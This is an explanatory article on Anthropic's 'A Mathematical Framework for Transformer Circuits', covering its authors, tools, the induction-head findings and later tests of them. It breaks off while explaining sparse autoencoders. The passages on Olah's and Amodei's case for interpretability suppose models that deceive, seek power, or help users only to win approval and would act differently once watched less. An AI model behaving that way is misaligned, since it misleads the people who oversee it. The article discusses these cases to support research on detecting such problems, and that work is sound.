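# Who wrote "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits"

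## The paper, its 25 authors and who did what

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* is a research paper about the inner workings of language models. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published it on 22 December 2021 with 25 authors. Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and Chris Olah did the core research. Olah led the project, according to the last line of the paper's author contributions statement. Elhage is listed first and Olah last, so the paper is usually cited as "Elhage et al."

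"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" became a founding text of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, while activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. The authors compare the task to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program.

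### What the authors wanted to do

Their reason for trying was safety. Developers and users keep discovering abilities in large language models, some of them harmful, even years after training. The authors argue that if researchers could read a model's computations directly, they might explain known safety problems more systematically, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate the problems of powerful models that nobody has built yet. But Elhage and colleagues call their results "initial, very preliminary steps" and say that fully reverse engineering a realistic model is a very long way off.

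Olah had already tried this on vision networks at OpenAI, where he helped to start the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that much can be learned by studying an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a vision network with around 10,000 neurons. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in the space of its activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear; that weights join features into circuits, which carry out identifiable computations; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

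Their best-documented example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images they generated to make one of these neurons fire showed curves, and the photographs that made it fire strongly had curves at the expected angle. They then used their account of how the network detects curves to set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, so their account is unlikely to be badly wrong.

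Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a researcher in effect has to consider 25 connections at once. Olah and his colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. After Olah moved to Anthropic, the problem turned out to be worse in language models.

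Olah is the only one of the Framework paper's 25 authors who also co-wrote *Zoom In*. He and his new colleagues thank two of his five *Zoom In* co-authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, in the acknowledgments.

### A transformer in outline

The new subject was the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes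 each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

No layer replaces what came before it. Each one reads the numbers at a position, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Write x for the numbers at all positions. An attention layer turns x into

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

with one term for each head, and the MLP layer that follows adds a term of its own. The residual stream is this running sum, at each position, of the token's embedding and every layer's output. It does no processing itself, but the layers have no other way to communicate. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication converts the sum into scores for the next token. Describing the network like this has a practical payoff: since the heads in a layer only ever add to the stream, a researcher can study them one at a time.

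A full-sized model was still out of reach, so the team began with the simplest transformers they could make. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP blocks. The toy models in the Framework paper have at most two layers and no MLP layers. The team left out MLP layers partly because attention heads raised problems the Circuits thread had never met, and they wanted to study these heads in isolation. The other reason was that they had made much less progress with MLP layers, and they call this "a major weakness of our work". The omission is large because Olah's earlier project had studied neurons, and the toy transformers have none.

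### The marks beside the names

The author list uses three symbols. An asterisk means "core research contributor" and appears beside Elhage, Nanda and Olsson. A dagger means "core infrastructure contributor" and appears beside Elhage, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann. Olah has only a double dagger, which marks him as the contact for correspondence.

Anyone who went by the symbols alone would therefore count three core researchers and miss the head of the project. But in the contributions statement, the authors describe the theory as the product of a year of conversation and experiment among Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah, and call all four "these core research contributors".

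The names seem to be in alphabetical order within blocks. Elhage, Nanda and Olsson come first, then the three infrastructure contributors who have no asterisk, then thirteen people from Amanda Askell to Kamal Ndousse. After them come five of the company's founders, from Dario Amodei to Sam McCandlish, and finally Olah, also a founder, on his own. The authors don't explain the order, so this is a guess from the pattern. If it is right, Elhage is listed first among the three partly because of alphabetical order. Olah is listed last, where many laboratory sciences put the senior author.

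### Theory, analysis and writing

The authors say it is "impossible to disentangle" everyone's contributions to the theory. Instead, they give one or two examples for each of the four, which they describe as a small part of what each person did.

Space in the residual stream is scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. Elhage found evidence of neurons that seem to free this memory by removing information. Their output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they read a piece of information and write back its negative, which cancels it. This helped the group think of the residual stream as a communication channel with limited capacity.

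Olsson, with help from other authors, carefully characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, which gave the group much of its understanding of what the different parts of a model do. Nanda improved the explanation of how attention heads compose, meaning how a head in one layer uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olah developed the framework's founding ideas and guided the theoretical work. He also discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

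Olah's credit covers the origin and direction of the whole theory, which fits with his having led the project. The other three are credited for particular pieces of it. Nanda's one line here doesn't reflect his full share, because he appears again under the next two headings.

Olah and Nanda analyzed the toy models, and this analysis fills most of the paper. Elhage made the attention-only models they worked on, and the analysis drew heavily on earlier experiments, many of them by Elhage and Olsson. Olah then wrote the first draft. Nanda made what the authors call "major pedagogical improvements" to it, and Elhage edited it for clarity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contributed heavily to the high-level framing, which presumably includes the opening argument about safety.

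Olsson's work is probably the hardest to see in the finished text. Part of it was on neurons, which the toy models lack, and part went into an internal website that the authors mention only to say how much it mattered to their thinking. They also note that experiments on large models informed the framework, although all the examples in the paper come from small ones.

### Garcon and PySvelte

The website ran on Garcon, software that Elhage created with help from Tom Brown, McCandlish and Olah. The authors call it the crucial piece of infrastructure behind their analysis. In a companion article under the same 25 names, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain why it was needed. With a small model, a researcher can open a programming notebook, run text through the network and look at any activation. A large model does not fit on one chip, or even on one computer with several chips, and there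 is no obvious way to do the same thing when the activations are spread across machines.

Garcon restored the old way of working. The researcher starts a server for a given model and connects to it from a notebook. The model has named "probe points", each holding a number or an array of numbers, and the researcher attaches a short function to one of them. When text runs through the model, the function can save those values or replace them. For example, a researcher can test what a neuron does by setting its activation to zero and seeing how the model's predictions change.

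The functions run on the server, next to the model, which can save a lot of time. To find the pieces of text that activate each neuron most, a researcher may have to run the model on millions of examples. A function on the server can keep the top ten for each neuron and discard the rest, whereas sending every activation back to the researcher would be orders of magnitude slower. Researchers use these lists to study a model neuron by neuron, and the website that Elhage and Olsson built let their colleagues browse them, edit a text and watch the activations and attention patterns change.

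Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. By December 2021 the company was using it for essentially all of its interpretability work, and other teams had adopted it too. Anthropic published a description of Garcon but not the program itself, which depended closely on the company's own model code. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda wrote the open-source library TransformerLens to try to give researchers outside the big companies a similar tool. In its notes, he credits Elhage and Olah with building Garcon and with showing him the value of good infrastructure for exploratory research.

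Anthropic did release the code of a second tool, PySvelte, which was mainly Olah's work. Researchers train and probe networks in the programming language Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are made for the web. PySvelte lets one person build a graphic with web technology, which colleagues who know nothing about the web can then call from Python with a single command. The included example displays attention patterns, and a variant of it appears in the Framework paper. Anthropic offered no support for the library, warned users that many features would not work unless they did some programming themselves, and archived it the day after the paper came out.

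### Why the list is so long

The Framework paper has 25 authors, compared with six for *Zoom In*, largely because the models came from different places. Olah's group at OpenAI took most of its examples from an existing vision network. The researchers at Anthropic, then less than a year old, depended on language models their colleagues were training, some of them large, and the authors credit that work as part of the research. They write that most of the company's technical staff contributed to the training system. They also credit the people who ran the computing cluster, and those who read drafts or let the authors try out explanations on them.

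The table gives the credits of the 21 authors outside the core four.

| Author | Credited with |
|---|---|
| Tom Henighan | Core work on model training; managing the cluster |
| Nicholas Joseph | Core work on model training; feedback on the writing |
| Ben Mann | Core work on model training; secure sharing of visualisations; testing explanations |
| Tom Conerly | Testing explanations |
| Nova DasSarma | Managing the cluster, including unusual jobs for interpretability |
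| Deep Ganguli | Testing explanations |
| Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Model training; feedback on the writing |
| Danny Hernandez | Model training; testing explanations |
| Andy Jones | Insights into the theory; model training |
| Liane Lovitt | Testing explanations |
| Kamal Ndousse | Model training |
| Dario Amodei | Insights into the theory; framing of the paper; high-level feedback |
| Tom Brown | Leading model training; help with Garcon; advice on the cluster; high-level feedback |
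| Jack Clark | Testing explanations; high-level feedback |
| Jared Kaplan | Insights into the theory; leading model training; feedback on the writing and at a high level |
| Sam McCandlish | Insights into the theory; leading model training; help with Garcon; advice on the cluster; high-level feedback |
| Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Jackson Kernion | No individual credit |

The five people in the last row are covered only by the general thanks to the technical staff for the training system and to everyone at Anthropic for feedback. So being one of the 25 authors is weak evidence that someone worked on interpretability. Most of them helped build the company's models or helped the other authors explain the work.

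### The founders on the list, and where they are now

Six of the 25 authors are co-founders of Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic counts seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and five others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, names the five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Daniela Amodei is the only one of the seven who is not an author of the Framework paper, and the authors thank her in the acknowledgments.

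Mann is a borderline case. He has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and the company notes in its filing that people often call him a co-founder, but it does not count him as one or include him in the group that controls the founders' votes. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes a company spokesperson who said it was "still fair" to give him the title. Nobody else on the paper has that kind of backing from the company. Some company-profile websites call other early employees co-founders, which is wrong by Anthropic's own count. Elhage, Nanda and Olsson were early staff.

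Lichtenberg reports that, as of October 2026, Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer, Brown its chief compute officer and McCandlish its chief architect, while Clark led the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company. Dario Amodei was still chief executive after the company's shares began trading in November, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Dina reports that Mann runs the company's experimental arm, Anthropic Labs, with Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram.

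## What the authors found in small transformers

The toy models in the Framework paper usually have twelve heads in each attention layer. The authors rewrote the equations that describe the models' computation without changing the computation itself. Running the new equations on a computer would be very slow, but they let a person break the computation into parts and read some of the models' behaviour directly from the weights.

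### How layers use the residual stream

Each layer multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix to read from it, and multiplies its own result by an output matrix before adding it back. Both steps are linear, meaning they only scale and add numbers. A researcher can therefore multiply the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer. The authors call the resulting values "virtual weights", and they measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

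The individual numbers in the stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It makes more sense to think of the stream as a space with many directions, where different layers can use different subspaces. A head often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the stream, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact.

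### Where a head looks and what it copies

Textbooks describe an attention head in several steps. At each position j, the head multiplies the stream's vector x_j by a value matrix, W_V, which gives a much shorter vector. For each position i, it then takes a weighted average of the short vectors from that position and all earlier ones. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O, to get a vector of the stream's full size. Elhage and colleagues collapse all this into one expression:

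h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

As before, x stands for the stream's vectors at all positions and h(x) for what the head adds to them. A is the attention pattern, a table whose entry A_ij is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, means that A mixes information across positions while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position. For a single position i, the formula says

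h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention pattern comes from two more matrices. Position i produces a query, W_Q x_i, and each position j that it can attend to produces a key, W_K x_j. The more closely the query matches the key, the more attention i gives to j. The softmax function turns the match scores into shares that add up to one.

A head therefore has two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key circuit, made from W_Q and W_K, determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value circuit, made from W_O and W_V, determines what the head copies from those tokens and how that changes the prediction. To justify this split, the authors imagine running a model twice, saving every attention pattern on the first run and forcing the model to use the saved patterns on the second. With the patterns frozen, the rest of an attention-only model is linear (ignoring a rescaling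 step called layer normalisation, as the authors mostly do), and its output is a sum of contributions from the input tokens.

### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers consists only of the embedding matrix, W_E, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, which produces the scores for the next token. The whole model is the product W_U W_E. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

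One attention layer makes the model a product of three steps: embed, attend, unembed. The authors multiply out the brackets, much as one would in school algebra, where u(1 + h₁ + h₂)e = ue + uh₁e + uh₂e. They call this path expansion. For the model T it gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)

Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions, and the sum runs over the heads h. Every term is now a complete path from an input token to the output scores. The direct path again contains the word-pair statistics, and each other path passes through exactly one head.

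Paths through a head produce what the authors call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first may be far back in the text. At the current token, the head looks back at an earlier token and raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. Most of the heads use this to copy, looking back at tokens that could plausibly come next and making them more likely. Some copying makes up for quirks in how the model splits text. A name such as "Ralph" may be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, so a head at "R" looks for an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

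To count the copying heads, the authors computed the eigenvalues of each head's W_U W_O W_V W_E, which gives the effect of every attended token on every score. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some set of tokens raise one another's scores. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, which agreed with the authors' inspection of the weights. They don't treat the measure as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

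The structure also explains a certain kind of mistake. A head might learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". Because the output-value circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", the head also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In symbols, a function of three tokens f(a, b, c) has to take the form f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), which can't express every combination. The authors found many such errors by reading the weights. They did not measure how much these errors worsen the model's predictions, or whether larger models make them too.

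"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to knowing how to query a huge database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

### Two layers and induction heads

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already includes the output of the first-layer heads. This allows composition, in which one head uses another's output. In query composition and key composition, the earlier head's output affects where the later head looks. In value composition, it affects what the later head copies. One head moves information from a first position to a second, and the next head moves it to a third. The authors call such a pair a virtual attention head.

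With twelve heads in each of the two layers, path expansion gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. To test whether the pairs mattered, the authors ran the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, limiting how many heads a path could pass through. The pairs made little difference to the model's predictions. Key composition did matter, mainly between the induction heads in the second layer and one first-layer head that mostly looks at the previous token.

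In the sequence A B C A, the first-layer head looks at the token just before each position and adds information about that token to the residual stream.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

At position 4, the induction head's query amounts to "A". Its keys come from the records in the right-hand column rather than from the tokens themselves. The only match is at position 2, where A is recorded as coming before. The head attends to that position, and its output-value circuit copies the token there, which raises the score of B, so the model predicts B.

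A one-layer model can't do this. A head at the final A could find the earlier A, but the token to copy is the next one, B, and nothing at B shows that it came after A. One-layer models can only copy a token to places where it would be plausible in general, while an induction head uses what followed A in this text.

Attention patterns on a familiar passage could be misleading, because a head might have memorised common phrases. The authors therefore also tested a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that was about to recur. This is strong evidence that they rely on repetition, since it is the only pattern in the sequence.

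The weights also support this account of induction heads. If the account is right, an induction head's query-key circuit should match a token with itself, and its output-value circuit should copy. Both circuits should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head in the model. The authors had picked these heads for their strong key composition, but they argue that this doesn't make the test circular, because heads with strong key composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

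### A faulty shortcut

The diagram that first drew attention to these heads contained an error. It showed how strongly each second-layer head composed with each first-layer head, using the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The authors meant to multiply the two heads' matrices and divide the norm of the product by the norms of the separate matrices.

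Their software changed the order of the multiplication to save time. AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ, and one can even be zero when the other is not. The team had accidentally computed something close to a detector for induction heads, which detected the composition they later explained but missed other kinds.

In a correction on the paper's page, Olah writes that the bug affected only this diagram. The corrected version still shows the important link to the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and another first-layer head, which looks at the last several tokens. The A B C A example therefore describes the simplest circuit, and the one in this model was somewhat more complicated. Both main arguments for induction heads still hold, because the random-token test did not use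 the faulty calculation and the other argument depends on the difference between positive and negative values, which a norm does not measure.

### What the toy models leave out

The larger problem is that the small models have no MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. They could write down how a neuron gets its input but could rarely say what it responded to. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

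They also didn't claim to have invented most of the mathematics. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues, on what self-attention networks can express, had derived the same expansion into paths. The new part was using the expansion to work out what a particular trained model does.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published the promised follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in March 2022, with Olsson as first author. They asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text in its input without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Because they couldn't yet read the weights of models with MLP layers, they redefined an induction head as any head that finds and copies the right token in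 a repeated random sequence.

They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change.

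To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear alongside it, the team altered the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which gives even a one-layer model what it needs for induction. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. In a more direct test, the team switched off induction heads and found that they accounted for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models.

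The team ran no such experiments on its full-scale models. But it found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

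Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large models. They thought it plausible that when induction heads form, models may be learning to compose layers in general, which would produce other useful mechanisms as well.

### What later tests found

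Later research has confirmed that induction heads appear suddenly, and researchers can now predict when. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted a formula that uses only the batch size (how many texts the model sees per update) and the length of each text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the points at which the heads actually emerged, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, but repeated word pairs in the training text did. The heads never formed when texts were 16 tokens or shorter.

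There is also good evidence that these heads do the copying in models with MLP layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after all their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. This would be expected if models develop induction heads because they need to copy.

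*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small open models it tested. But removing the MLP layer beside the strongest induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head itself, so copying may not depend on attention alone.

The broader claim about in-context learning has held up less well. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. If a researcher adds that representation to a run without useful examples, the model can often still do the task.

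They tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some heads do a little of the work of both induction heads and function-vector heads, so when the researchers removed one type, they spared the strongest heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, although their lead shrank as models grew.

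The two papers largely measured different things. Olsson's team said it was using the loss measure, which it considered more general. But if "in-context learning" means few-shot learning, the 2022 hypothesis is probably wrong for all but small models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three 3-billion-parameter models. They also found that few-shot learning depended more on induction heads when a model reused layers, by running them twice or copying them during training.

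Induction heads might still be a necessary stage. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads start as induction heads early in training and later become function-vector heads, but saw none change in the other direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model that got no credit for tokens it could have predicted by induction, which were 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normal model's.

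Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming the capital of a country that isn't among the examples, it scored 19.5% against the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers made sure the answer appeared nowhere in the examples, it did better than the normal model, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. It still developed function-vector heads, and its training showed no sudden jump. In the normal model, the jump in the 2022 measure disappeared once the researchers left out tokens that copying could predict, so the measure had mostly been tracking copying.

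This makes it unlikely that few-shot learning needs the abrupt change Olsson's team described. It doesn't show that a model can do without induction altogether, because the altered model still had one head that scored above 80% on the test for induction heads, while the normal model had 12 such heads.

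## Olah, Elhage and Olsson after 2021, and the case for full understanding

Olah, Elhage and Olsson stayed at Anthropic after the Framework paper came out. Elhage has since left interpretability for other work at the company, and Olsson seems to have done the same. Olah has continued to work on interpretability and has made the fullest public case for trying to understand networks completely.

### Three careers

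Olah has no university degree. In 2012 he took a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship to go straight into research. He later spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he built tools for visualising what happens inside neural networks and helped launch DeepDream, a program that turned photographs into dreamlike images. He also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early list of research problems in the field, and helped found Distill. He led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left to help start Anthropic. Most of these details come from Rob Wiblin's introduction to a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

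An online encyclopedia entry, *Chris Olah*, cites major press coverage that describes him as leading interpretability work at Anthropic. It's unclear whether he still ran the team day to day in late 2026, but he still had a large say in the company. *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists him among the seven founders who control just over half the votes. His public role has also grown beyond research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) profiled him in *Who is Chris Olah?* after he sat beside the Pope at the Vatican and told the technology industry that it can't govern itself.

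Elhage came to AI from software engineering. He worked at Ksplice, whose product updates the core of Linux without a restart, and stayed on after Oracle bought the company. At the payments company Stripe, he was a founding member of the project that built Sorbet, a tool for catching errors in Ruby programs. This background may help explain why he built so much of the software behind the Framework paper. In 2022 he was first author of "Toy Models of Superposition", the group's main attempt to explain why neurons are hard to read. He now works on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

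Olsson had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to an aggregator's copy of her professional profile, dated June 2026, she works on Claude's behaviour and on tools for improving it, but this information is second-hand and may be out of date.

Elhage and Olsson were still interpretability researchers in August 2022, when Andrey Kurenkov interviewed them for The Gradient's episode *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*. They spent about half an hour of the 47-minute episode on mechanistic interpretability, the toy transformers, and the evidence that induction heads make in-context learning possible. They ended by discussing what should come next and replicating the results. We can't infer what either of them thinks of the research now from their later job changes, since people change teams for many reasons.

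### Why Olah wants to understand everything

Olah's interest in networks starts from the fact that people can train them to translate well and recognise what is in a photograph, though nobody knows how to write a program that does either. He told Wiblin that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do these things, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it.

He was less sure about AI safety, and said he had often been wrong about it. He thought that theorising in advance could easily mislead people, and preferred to look at real systems and find out how they might be unsafe. So his argument doesn't depend on any one theory of how AI will go wrong.

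The case for full understanding depends on the limits of testing. Developers can only test a model in situations they have thought of, and even then good behaviour may not show that the model is safe, because it could be doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose one model helps its users because it is trying to help, and another because it is trying to win approval. They might give the same answers in every test, then act very differently once helping no longer brings approval. A researcher who knew what each model was computing could tell them apart beforehand, and might also find problems nobody had thought to test for.

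For Olah, knowing how a piece of a network works means understanding it well enough to write its weights by hand, as he and his colleagues had done with curve detectors. He argued that the field needed some results this solid because networks are so easy to misunderstand. This standard limits researchers to very small pieces. In 2021, the largest circuit he thought anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

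He called this the main downside of his approach but was optimistic about overcoming it. Some patterns recur throughout a network, so a researcher who understands one example may understand many. Large models might also be easier to read in some respects. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay for a lot of human labour to audit a network. Researchers might also be able to group circuits into larger structures, much as biologists group cells into tissues, and answer some safety questions at that level.

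In the most hopeful case, people would understand "absolutely everything" inside a very powerful AI system and could be confident that it wasn't lying to or manipulating them. They might even learn from it. Olah especially liked the idea of "microscope AI", a system people would use mainly to study what it has learned about the world. He admitted that this would be harder to achieve than other kinds of AI and probably less competitive. But he found it beautiful, and he thought there would be something sad about a future in which people lived safely and happily in a world they didn't understand.

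He also described how interpretability could help if it fell short of full understanding. Researchers might understand one part of a model, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative at that moment. If that was too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again. If they couldn't count on catching problems in the final system, those they caught earlier would at least help society judge how risky these systems were becoming.

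The fallbacks make his position easier to defend. Because partial success is useful too, someone can think the attempt worthwhile without believing that complete understanding is likely. But the fallbacks also leave room for the objection that if partial success is the likely outcome, it might be better to aim for it directly.

### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei made the case more urgently in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wanted a "brain scan" for advanced models that would be very likely to reveal many problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round the safeguards. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI scans to follow a treatment.

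Like Olah, Amodei relied on the gap between a model's behaviour and its mechanism, but he concentrated on deception. He wrote that interacting with a model to find out whether it is deceitful is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He thought people disagreed so much about the danger because they had no way to catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, which left them with theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable.

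Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so on his own forecasts, this ability to diagnose models could easily come years too late. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and he supported limits on chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two might give them time to finish.

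Amodei's best evidence that interpretability has practical value was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the teams knew that something was wrong and Amodei doesn't claim that they needed the tools to find it.

### Superposition

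By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic had spent more than three years on the problem that the Framework paper had mostly left aside. The team could interpret a few neurons in its language models, but Amodei describes the vast majority as "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, which Olah had already suspected in vision networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition", published in September 2022 with Elhage as first author and Olah as last, showed that superposition can happen and when. The authors trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number stood for a feature, meaning something that might or might not be present in the input. If x is the list of features and W is the matrix that compresses it, the network's reconstruction is

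x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The compressed version, Wx, has fewer numbers than x, so the network can't give every feature its own dimension.

In one example, five features of differing importance had to fit into two dimensions. When all five were always present, the network kept only the two most important and placed them at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon.

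Features that share dimensions interfere, so when one is present, others seem to be slightly present too. But if features are rare, two of them seldom appear together, and the offsets and the ReLU can remove much of the small error that remains. The network then gains more from storing extra features than it loses through interference. Language has a vast number of concepts and any one text involves few of them, so one would expect language models to store extra features this way too.

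"Toy Models of Superposition" explained why superposition mattered for safety. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, researchers would need to make a claim about everything in it, which requires a full list of its features. The neurons could serve as that list if each had one meaning, but with superposition they don't. A researcher who understands half of a model can't say that the other half is harmless. In "Interpretability Dreams", a short essay from 2023, Olah treated superposition as the main obstacle to laying a foundation on which he hoped researchers could build an understanding of larger structures and eventually of safety.

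The toy networks show that superposition is a sensible solution for a network with few dimensions and many rare features, but not how much of the confusion in a real language model comes from it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, write that researchers also looked beyond single neurons because the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and because facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap now think neurons are more readable than this suggested. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the vision network he and Olah had studied together.

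### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. Anthropic and other groups settled on sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a list of activations a from the model and rewrites it as a much longer list f, nearly all of which is zero. In a common version, the two steps are

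f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

a′ = W₂f + b₂

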